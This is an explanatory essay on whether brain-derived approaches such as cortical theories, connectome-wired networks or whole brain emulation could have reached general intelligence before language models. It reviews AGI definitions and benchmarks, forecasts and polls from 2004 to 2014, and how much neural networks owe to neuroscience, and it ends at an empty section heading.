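# Could neuroscience-inspired AI or whole brain emulation have reached general intelligence before language models?

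## What would it mean for a brain-derived system to come first?

Neuroscience-inspired artificial intelligence is the attempt to build intelligent machines by copying something about how brains work. Whole brain emulation, its most literal form, would mean scanning one particular brain in fine detail and running a software copy that behaves as the original did. Before about 2018, several research programmes aimed to reach general machine intelligence in one of these ways, but language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, got further first. Whether a brain-derived system could have come first depends heavily on what counts as brain-derived, and on what language models have achieved and when they achieved it.

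### Neurons, networks and language models

Nervous systems consist largely of cells called neurons. A neuron collects signals from other neurons and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a fibre. The fibre usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction where the spike releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience, which is a large part of how animals learn.

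An artificial neural network keeps the outline of this and drops nearly everything else. Each unit takes in numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the stand-in for the strength of a synapse), adds up the results along with an offset $b$, and puts the sum through a simple function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The units sit in layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. Training means finding weights that make the final output useful. The standard method is backpropagation. The computer runs an example through the network and calculates a single number $L$ for how wrong the output was. It then works backwards, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would have changed $L$, and it shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

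$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. So one overall error ends up adjusting every weight in the network. (Whether a brain could do anything similar is an old dispute, and one of the rival routes grew out of it.)

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the loss $L$ is large when it gave a low probability to the piece that actually followed. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Because each prediction depends on all the preceding text, a user can put a task into that text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as in-context learning, in which the text describes the task, perhaps with some worked examples, and the model continues it with an answer while its weights stay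 the same.

### Whether anything has general intelligence yet

General intelligence means competence across most of the cognitive tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones. People disagree about whether the systems of 2026 have it, and OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra that September made the disagreement public. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither man named a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted.

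The nearest thing to a test of unfamiliar tasks is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all of the games. GPT-6 Astra's score depends on the harness, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) describes as the software around a model that sets its tools and what it remembers between requests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the test-maker, ARC Prize, reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The like-for-like comparison is therefore 62.7% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, which is still a very big jump.

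With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but it didn't. However, ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, so a near-perfect score leaves most of that definition untested.

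Others think the matter was settled before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answered yes on the strength of earlier models. As Johnson reports for the university, they define general intelligence as breadth across domains plus real depth within them, and they don't require perfection or universal mastery, since no individual person has either. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and applies the kinds of test battery that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero on one of the ten abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, lists the storage of long-term memories as a prominent gap. These scores predate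 Astra, so they are better evidence of how demanding the standard is than of where the newest systems stand. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a looser standard, the level of most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still says only that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it.

### The date to beat

The date that a brain-derived system would have had to beat is therefore best given as a range, and 2020 to 2026 seems about right.

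The early end is GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described a language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), ten times as many as any comparable predecessor. They tested it on more than two dozen datasets and some newly made tasks without changing its weights. The model received an instruction and, in the condition with the most examples, typically 10 to 100 of them. It scored 71.2% on one set of trivia questions, better than models specially trained to answer from memory. It could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use a new word after seeing one definition of it. It did poorly on other tasks, including judging whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model was learning new tasks from the examples or recognising patterns it had met in training,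 which matters if general intelligence has to cover unfamiliar tasks.

GPT-3 had breadth but little else on the list. For some people that is enough. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "We got AGI when we started to have language", and he counts even the barely articulate first large language models as general. The late end of the range is for people who also require competence in unfamiliar settings and think that Astra or its contemporaries have it. Anyone with a stricter standard has to put the date in the future. Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, has such a standard, since he says a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet. If he is right, no system has reached general intelligence yet, and asking whether a brain-derived system could come first calls for a forecast,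 not a counterfactual.

The standard a brain-derived system would have to meet depends on the date. In 2020, it would only have needed to match GPT-3's patchy competence across a wide range of tasks. Requiring a full human mind by then would hold the brain routes to a standard that language models didn't meet. A system with until 2026 would have six more years but a much harder target.

### Four degrees of closeness to the brain

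"Brain-derived" is also a broad term. It covers any system whose design or wiring comes from measurements or theories of real brains, and systems can be brain-derived to at least four degrees.

In the loosest sense, a brain-derived system is a network whose units resemble neurons in outline. Every artificial neural network fits this description, including language models, so if this were enough, a brain-derived system did come first. How much else language models owe to neuroscience is a separate question. The resemblance is slight. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, grade models on a scale from pure simulation to full emulation, and typical artificial networks sit at the bottom on several counts, with one type of neuron and no representation of time.

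A system is more closely related to the brain if its algorithm comes from a theory of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Regions of the cortex that do quite different jobs look broadly similar, so some researchers suspect that they all run one common algorithm. Cortical theories are proposals for what that algorithm is, meant to be built in software. Predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict their inputs and learn from the errors, has inspired work of this sort. Predictive coding networks are artificial networks that implement this theory. Each layer computes and corrects errors locally, whereas backpropagation sends one overall error back through the whole network. This approach takes an idea from the brain but doesn't use measurements of its wiring.

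A network wired from a connectome is closer still. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. The builders use a simplified model neuron for each neuron on the map and connect these model neurons as the real ones are connected in the animal. The model neurons are often spiking units, which send brief pulses as most biological neurons do, though many spiking networks aren't wired from a real brain. But a wiring diagram leaves out most of what the neurons and synapses do. Zanichelli and colleagues note that firing rates, timing and synaptic properties can't be determined from connectivity alone and have to come from recordings of living neurons.

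Whole brain emulation is the closest degree, and it needs a more careful definition than the rest.

### Simulation and emulation

The field still uses the definition from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after a workshop there. An emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce a system's outward results, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation mimics only the results.

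Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally in a footnote. Take a system whose state $x(t)$ changes according to $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, where $I$ is the input, and whose output is $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A model has its own state $X(t)$, update rule $F$ and output function $G$. The model simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if $F = f$ as well, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No brain model could strictly meet these definitions, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and a copy would soon drift away from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a looser standard, which requires the copy to stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original under the same noise.

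Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but it is a simulation because it has learned the statistics of the text and nothing about the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there isn't one. A better language model would not close this gap, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of a brain.

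Emulation is attractive in this counterfactual because people already have general intelligence. A faithful enough copy of a person's brain would have it too, and the builders would not need to know why. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that an emulation needs only a database of all the relevant low-level facts about the brain, plus the update rules, which govern how neurons respond to inputs and how synapses change over time. They also thought that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody working on artificial intelligence could tell how far away success was.

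The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be modelled, from abstract modules of thought to quantum interactions. Most of the workshop's participants expected the level needed for emulation to lie somewhere between spiking networks and models that also track the chemistry inside each cell. More abstract models require far more understanding of how the brain works, while more detailed ones require far more computing power. Choosing between a cortical theory and an emulation is in a sense a bet on which of these would be easier to get.

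### What counts as a live possibility

A brain-derived system could realistically have come first if a few plausible changes to actual events would have led it to general intelligence before language models and every other machine-learning approach. The changes must be few and plausible because almost anything could have come first if enough of history were different. To count as brain-derived, a system must resemble the brain more closely than neural networks in general do.

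The last condition matters because removing language models from history would not by itself have put a brain-derived system first. Even if nobody had thought of training huge networks on text, other researchers would still have been training networks on images, or on games by trial and error, with the same chips and the same backpropagation. The word "plausible" also limits which changes to history count. A much larger foundation grant in 2009 would be a small change, but a complete map of a human brain by 2015 would be a large one, since the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses was still about one cubic millimetre when Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025.

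How much history would have to change for a brain-derived system to come first depends on why brain-based approaches lagged. The obvious candidates are too little computing power, too little money and too little scientific understanding. If the problem was money, one rich enthusiast might have been enough. Computing power would have been harder to increase, because mass markets drive improvements in chips (*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* relied on that trend to estimate when emulation hardware would arrive), and faster chips would also have helped competing approaches. A lack of understanding would have been the hardest to fix, because nobody can simply decide to make a discovery earlier.

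In a passage on when large companies might take an interest in emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that if scanning or computing is the bottleneck, extra funding can fairly easily scale up the facilities, but that limits in neuroscience understanding are "less responsive to investment". They had no data behind this judgement, but it counts against the hope that emulation could skip the science. An emulation may not need a theory of intelligence, but it does need the update rules, which are part of neuroscience. On their account, a generous funder in 2009 could have bought microscopes and supercomputers fairly quickly, but would still have had to wait for the update rules.

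## Which route did researchers expect to succeed?

Between about 2004 and 2014, many people who forecast general intelligence expected its design to be based on the brain. They disagreed about how closely a machine would have to copy the brain. Some wanted to rewrite only its algorithms for ordinary computers, while others expected a detailed copy of the brain to succeed first. None of the forecasts and polls from those years described here mentions a program that learns by predicting text.

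### Copying the algorithms

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer best known for the PalmPilot handheld computer, popularized the algorithmic approach in his book *On Intelligence* (2004). He argued that the cortex stores patterns and uses them to predict what comes next, and that engineers who understood how it does this could build intelligent machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took a similar view in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He thought researchers would reverse-engineer the brain region by region, working out what each one computes and reproducing it in software. He expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation.

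In December 2009, Shane Legg was studying neuroscience at University College London, a year before he co-founded DeepMind. In a blog post that month, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that he expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about $10^{18}$ operations per second by 2020. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

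Legg thought neuroscience had already supplied some of them. There was good evidence that the brain learns from rewards by temporal difference learning, a method also used in machine learning, in which the learner corrects its forecast of future reward whenever a later forecast differs from an earlier one. A commenter objected that he had read a fair number of neuroscience papers without finding anything distinctly relevant to AGI. Legg answered that each finding was a hint that a method could be part of a working design, and that together the hints rapidly shrank the space designers had to search.

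Legg suspected that neuroscientists studying the cortex, by contrast, wouldn't be of much use to people building AGI for at least five years. He expected much better wiring maps soon, but he didn't think wiring alone would explain much. Researchers also had limited means of observing the cortex at work, and they would still have to interpret even good recordings. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would instead produce generative models of sequences powerful enough to do the cortex's job inside a larger system. He put the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI at 2025, with an average of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036.

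Legg's forecast comes closest of any from this period to what happened. A language model is a generative model of sequences, it came out of machine learning, and 2025 falls within the range of dates for which people now claim general intelligence. He was wrong about the details, since language models use none of the techniques he listed, and he expected the generative model to be one component of a design that resembled the brain overall. His forecast still matters for the counterfactual because it shows that someone in the field, and so well disposed towards neuroscience, could predict in 2009 that machine learning would overtake the cortex researchers.

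Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, had gone back to university for a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". In August 2010 he gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on a "systems neuroscience" approach to AGI. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis rejected two older approaches. Programmers had tried to write down all the rules of thought by hand, but he believed the mind was too subtle for that. Other researchers were trying to replicate the brain's physical networks, which he compared to mapping every star in the universe. He also thought this was the wrong level to study, like trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors.

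Hassabis wanted to identify the methods the brain uses and implement them in whatever way suited computer hardware. In the talk, he gave the example of the brain replaying experiences during sleep to extract general principles. He was particularly interested in how people get from perception to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is, which he said no machine-learning algorithm did well. In Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an interview from the same week, he said that AGI through detailed brain models was "at least 50 years away".

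Chris Eliasmith, who builds large models of brain function, was more hopeful about brain-like systems in general. In *Prediction is difficult, especially about the future*, he expected neurally inspired models to succeed where earlier AI had failed, partly because several projects were building chips to run millions or billions of model neurons in real time.

### Copying the brain itself

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Swiss Blue Brain Project to simulate brain tissue cell by cell, made the boldest claim about copying a brain in detail. On 22 July 2009, he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he could simulate a human brain within ten years and would then send a hologram to talk to the audience. Ten years later, *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (Yong, 2019) reported that he had not simulated one.

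Markram's statements make it hard to treat this as a considered forecast. According to Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he said in 2006 that the project would "probably" outlive everyone involved. After the ten years were up, he told Yong that he had never set out to make an artificial intelligence and had wanted a test bed for scientists' hypotheses. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay objected that this was circular, because scientists would need very advanced ideas about the brain before they could build the simulation meant to test those ideas.

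Markram's rival Dharmendra Modha, of IBM, announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain in November 2009. He forecast that by 2019 the most powerful supercomputer could run a basic model of a human brain in real time. Markram called the work a "hoax". The computational neuroscientist Sejnowski (2010) explained in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* that the quarrel was about detail. Modha's neurons were little more than cell bodies that emitted simplified spikes, whereas Markram's had branching fibres and many of the channels through which real neurons pass signals. Both simulations ran far slower than real time, and neither had senses or a body. Sejnowski thought their activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy than anything a cat does. He allowed that the 2019 date might hold for the hardware, but said the result would at best resemble a baby's brain, "or perhaps a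 psychotic one".

When the roadmap from the Oxford workshop on whole brain emulation came out in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson, who had taken part in the workshop, wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that emulation was "the most likely route to artificial intelligence". Part of the case came from the roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom thought that extrapolating existing technology might be enough to reach emulation. Hanson also pointed to slow progress in AI research. He had informally asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in twenty years, and they usually answered five to ten per cent, which would leave centuries of work at a steady pace.

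The weak point is the assumption that AI progress would stay steady. It sped up greatly soon afterwards, and a survey of the previous twenty years could not have ruled that out. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes cheap emulations and uses mostly economics to work out what a world full of them would be like.

Nick Bostrom, Sandberg's co-author on the roadmap, was less sure that emulation would succeed first. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he judged that it would not succeed within about fifteen years, because it needed several difficult technologies that nobody had yet developed. He thought an AI breakthrough in that time was also unlikely but conceivable, because somebody might have the right insight. On this reasoning, emulation is the more predictable route, but AI is more likely than emulation to arrive early.

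Dedicated studies of emulation mostly looked half a century ahead. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) asked whether emulation could arrive by 2063. They divided the problem into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings for it. Their largest technical uncertainty was whether anyone could develop tiny probes to collect data from neurons inside a living brain. They were also unsure whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They combined these uncertainties into four scenarios and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation succeeds.

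That conclusion depends on which technologies the forecast considers. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, pointed out that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies emulation needs, so slow progress on one of the others could delay emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to address this by repeatedly simulating the technologies' development under different assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all. More recently, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* still expected that emulating a human brain would take decades.

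### What the polls found

On 16 January 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute polled the audience at its own conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, a rate of about 41%, mainly from people in philosophy, computing and AI. One question was how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain. Of the 32 people who circled one of the three answers, 8 chose "extremely close to biology", which the form explained as whole brain emulation. Another 12 chose "substantially inspired by biology", and 12 chose "completely artificial", related to the brain as planes are to birds.

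So 20 of 32 people expected something at least substantially inspired by biology. But the result does not differ significantly from an even three-way split, and the middle answer is vague. A respondent who thought of artificial neural networks as inspired by the brain could have circled it while imagining something quite like today's systems. The form had no option for language models as such. Eth (2017) had no separate category for them either, and still divided the main paths into algorithms that programmers devise, machines with some features of the brain's architecture, and emulation.

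The 2011 poll also had a free-text question about which milestones would mean that human-level machines were within five years. Eight of the 24 answers mentioned emulation or uploading, mostly of an animal such as a mouse, a dog or a monkey. Others named the Turing test, a toddler's level of intelligence, or agreement on the core algorithms of the human brain.

In the larger survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent questionnaires to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. These came from 43 participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, 72 participants in two conferences on AGI, 26 members of the Greek AI association, and 29 of the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The survey asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents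 could choose as many of the 17 options as they liked.

| Approach | Share of respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Other methods, currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
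| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |

Language modelling was not among the options. More than a third of respondents did choose each of what turned out to be its main ingredients: neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. Slightly more chose neuroscience than neural networks, but the difference is too small to mean anything in a sample like this.

The 29% for emulation came mostly from the AGI conference-goers, who supplied roughly two-thirds of the votes for it. Emulation was chosen by 46% of that group and by none of the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences the AGI group came from. The most-cited authors had their own bias, since they had made their careers in a competing field, but they were also the most likely to know how AI was progressing. Müller and Bostrom put little weight on the list, which they described as an eclectic mix. They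 included the question partly to get people thinking before asking them for dates.

An older poll, which Müller and Bostrom first published, suggests that mainstream AI researchers were doubtful about the brain routes well before that. Participants at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary voted on the earliest date at which people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Only 25 of 89 chose a date within 25 years or said that the understanding already existed. Just over half chose "never" or the longest period on offer, "100 years or more".

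### How much weight these forecasts can bear

The polls and forecasts are good evidence that informed people took the brain routes seriously, which makes it harder to dismiss as hindsight the idea that one of them could have come first. Funders took these routes seriously too: in 2013 the European Union promised €1 billion for Markram's Human Brain Project.

These forecasts are much weaker evidence that any of the routes would have worked. Most respondents selected themselves by attending a conference on the subject or choosing to reply. In the comments on his post, Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no online presence and kept AGI out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks, so the public forecasts come from an unusual minority. Carl Shulman asked him how he could be 90% confident in an 18-year window when people of similar ability disagreed. Legg replied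 that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was quite likely a biased sample.

The even split in the 2011 poll might show only that respondents didn't know which route would win, not that several routes could have won. A geologist might likewise give three sites equal odds of holding oil because she doesn't know which, if any, has it, although the oil is already under one of them or under none. If the update rules for neurons were decades out of reach, emulation could not have come first in 2020, however many people in 2011 thought it might.

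The dates respondents gave also suggest that even the strongest supporters of the brain routes would have been surprised to see one succeed by the time language models did. In the larger survey, the median respondent put a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040, by any route. The AGI conference-goers, who were the keenest on emulation, gave the same two years. Their definition required more than GPT-3's uneven competence, so the dates aren't exactly comparable.

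## How much do language models owe to neuroscience?

The language models that those forecasters overlooked descend partly from a theory of the brain. How much this matters depends on the kind of influence. Neuroscience caused a step toward them if the people who took it were trying to explain nervous systems. It loosely suggested a step if it gave engineers a hint that they then developed for their own purposes. Sometimes engineers had a method first and neuroscientists matched it to the brain afterwards, so neuroscience provided some encouragement but not the idea.

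### Neurons that compute and learn

Artificial neural networks began with the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts. The historian Abraham traces their collaboration in *(Physio)logical Circuits*. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts reduced what physiologists then believed about neurons to five assumptions. A neuron either fires or doesn't. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same time. The only significant delay is at the synapse. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing, and the wiring never changes.

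From these assumptions they proved that formulas of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") can describe any network without loops. They also showed how to build a network that behaves as a given formula describes. For example, they designed a small network that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object touched briefly to the skin feels hot.

Their neuron is almost a special case of the unit in a modern network. The weights are whole numbers, and the unit compares their sum with a threshold $\theta$:

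$$y = 1 \text{ if } w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n > \theta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

An inhibitory synapse's veto doesn't fit this formula. But McCulloch and Pitts proved that, apart from timing, networks with a veto can do exactly the same things as networks in which inhibition only raises the threshold by one, which is equivalent to a weight of −1.

Neuroscience clearly caused this step, although McCulloch and Pitts also relied heavily on logic and cited only books on logic. They knew that learning changes real neurons, but they replaced any network that learns with an equivalent fictitious one whose connections stay fixed, and they insisted that this equivalence was not a factual explanation. Their model therefore lacks the adjustment of weights, on which every language model depends.

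Frank Rosenblatt supplied a version of it. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he asked how an organism senses information, how it stores it, and how the stored information affects recognition and behaviour. He thought science had made appreciable progress only on the first question. His perceptron was a "hypothetical nervous system" with which he hoped to predict learning curves from neurological variables, and neurological variables from learning curves. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, credit him with showing how a network might learn gradually from feedback. Rosenblatt was clearly trying to explain brains, so neuroscience caused this step too.

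Backpropagation is a more mixed case. Hassabis and colleagues write that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in the parallel distributed processing (PDP) movement were the first to see what it meant for intelligence. In 1986 this group proposed that thought emerges from many simple units working at once, when most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols one step at a time. PDP researchers also represented words and sentences as patterns of numbers spread over many units, as language models do now. Language models therefore owe a real debt to people who were studying the mind, but the algorithm itself is an application of the chain rule, and deriving it required no measurements of the brain.

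Geoffrey Hinton, a member of the PDP group, said on an October 2023 panel recorded by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023) that people explored neural networks only because of neuroscience, since it isn't very plausible at first that big networks of simple units could do complicated things by changing the strengths of their connections. He also credited neuroscience with two smaller contributions. Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them, came from thinking about neurons that sometimes fail to spike. The function $f(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaced a smooth S-shaped curve in many networks, came from colleagues who told him that the curve was a poor model of a neuron.

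### Vision and reward

Language models share an origin with convolutional networks, which recognise images, but did not develop from them. Convolutional networks still influenced language models, because their success in 2012 persuaded many researchers that deep networks worked. Ilya Sutskever, who worked with Hinton on the network that won that year's ImageNet competition, later co-founded OpenAI.

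The history of convolutional networks starts with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who reported in 1959 that cells in a cat's visual cortex each respond to light in a particular patch of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima designed a layered network around their findings in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such a network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) treats convolutional networks as a leading example of neuroscience driving AI.

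Convolutional networks drew on Hubel and Wiesel's research on cats, but they assume that the units in a layer are shifted copies of one another. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, the Harvard cognitive scientist Gershman (2024) went back to the 1959 paper and found that the cells were not. The patches of the visual field they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and varied in shape. Yet the false assumption made the networks practical, because one small set of weights could serve the whole image, which drastically cut the number of weights to learn.

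Temporal difference learning also has two histories. If $V(s)$ is the forecast of the reward to come from situation $s$, the correction after moving to situation $s'$ and receiving a reward $r$ is:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Hassabis and colleagues stress that the method explains second-order conditioning. Suppose a dog has learned that a bell means food, and a light then regularly comes before the bell. The dog starts responding to the light, although food has never directly followed it. When the light gives way to the bell, $r$ is zero, but $V(s')$ for the bell is already high, so the forecast for the light rises.

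Gershman accepts that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed the method, were interested in animals, but he doubts that the animal data led them to it. They published on conditioning in 1981 and 1990, using largely the same data, but only the later work had the algorithm. In between, they had slowly clarified the engineering problem. This doesn't prove that the data didn't help, since people can take years to work out how to use a good clue. His point about the brain is stronger, because the evidence linking the method to dopamine came in the 1990s, after the algorithm. So one of the findings that Legg's 2009 post treated as a hint from neuroscience was a match found afterwards.

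Language models use reward learning, if at all, in the later stage of training, when developers reward good answers. GPT-3 had a broad range of abilities in 2020 without that stage.

### Attention and text prediction

Attention is the part of a language model that lets it use earlier words selectively. The network gives each position in the text three lists of numbers, called a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the current position's query with every available key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted sum of the values:

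$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Machine translation researchers introduced an early version in 2014. The transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models now use, does without the step-by-step loops of earlier text networks and relies on attention to connect words.

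Zador and colleagues say that mechanisms in the brain "loosely inspired" attention networks. Hassabis and colleagues use attention to illustrate how AI researchers have imported insights from neuroscience, "often in an unspoken way". An unspoken influence is hard to check, and the mechanisms differ in an important way. Hassabis and colleagues describe primate visual attention as processing one region after another. Some engineers have built networks that similarly take successive glimpses of an image, but the transformers used in language models weigh all the available words at once.

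Content-addressable memory is a better candidate for an idea that language models borrowed from neuroscience. A system with this kind of memory finds an item by its content instead of its location, which is roughly how queries and keys work. Hassabis and colleagues credit neuroscience with the idea, tracing it to a 1982 paper by John Hopfield. But Hopfield's model is an attractor network, and Gershman lists attractor networks among the ideas that neuroscience took from physics.

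Next-word prediction developed separately from neuroscience and predates the idea, long promoted by Hawkins and others, that the cortex predicts. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, produced English-like text by choosing words according to how often they follow one another. The comparison with brains came later. On the CBMM panel, Sutskever cited "mounting evidence" that networks and brains represent images and language more similarly than one might expect, and he didn't think anyone could easily have foreseen this.

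The table gives a verdict on each step. The first two verdicts rest on the original authors' stated aims. The others depend more on later reviews and on how the methods work, so they are less certain.

| Step | Part played by neuroscience |
|---|---|
| Threshold neuron, 1943 | Caused it, together with logic |
| Perceptron, 1958 | Caused it, together with psychology |
| Convolutional networks, 1980–1989 | Loosely suggested them |
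| Backpropagation and the PDP group, 1986 | Caused the interest in networks, but not the algorithm |
| Temporal difference learning, 1980s | Animal behaviour loosely suggested it; brain evidence matched it afterwards |
| Attention, 2014 | Loosely suggested it at most |
| Transformer, 2017 | No clear part beyond attention |
| Next-word prediction at scale, 2018–2020 | Matched to it afterwards |

### Which way the ideas flowed

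Zador and his 26 co-authors call neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. The co-authors include LeCun, Hawkins and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. Gershman replies that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience.

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as neuroscience's influence. Hassabis and colleagues define neuroscience to include psychology and the study of behaviour, so conditioning experiments count in its favour. Gershman treats the same experiments as weak inspiration from animal learning, and says that biology played very little role. Zador and colleagues use an even broader standard than Hassabis, pointing out that John von Neumann drew on what he knew of the brain when he designed the standard computer architecture in the 1940s. By that standard, neuroscience would deserve some credit for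 all software that runs on such computers, not only language models.

Gershman lists four standard examples of brain-inspired AI, including the work of McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt, but examines only convolutional networks and reinforcement learning because he wants specific contributions that go beyond general ideas about neural computation. Language models, however, took mostly those general ideas from neuroscience. Both sides can therefore be right, since neuroscience started the search but had little to do with the later steps. Zador and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the guidance AI still takes from neuroscience often relies on findings that are decades old. They blame a shortage of people trained in both fields, though they were arguing for funding to train more.

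Gershman also argues more broadly that scientists can't find the principle behind neural recordings just by looking at them. They have to know what sort of structure to look for, and in neuroscience that knowledge has often come from outside the field, as when information theory shaped models of how neurons encode signals. If he is right, better recordings in 2005 would not have been enough to reveal the algorithm of the cortex. Somebody would first have needed the right mathematical idea, which machine learning researchers could also have used.

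The best counterexample is probably experience replay. In 2010 Hassabis talked about how the brain replays experiences during sleep. DeepMind's game-playing network of 2015 stored its experiences and learned from them again offline. Hassabis and colleagues say this was directly inspired by theories of how the hippocampus and the cortex share the work of memory. So copying the brain at the level of algorithms could work, although in this case it produced a system that played Atari games.

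Both camps think neuroscience is useful for checking AI methods. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that is a reason to keep working on it. Gershman calls this convergence, and Hassabis and colleagues call it validation. Such a check helps a field choose among methods it already has, but the stricter brain routes needed much more from neuroscience.

### Why Hinton changed his mind

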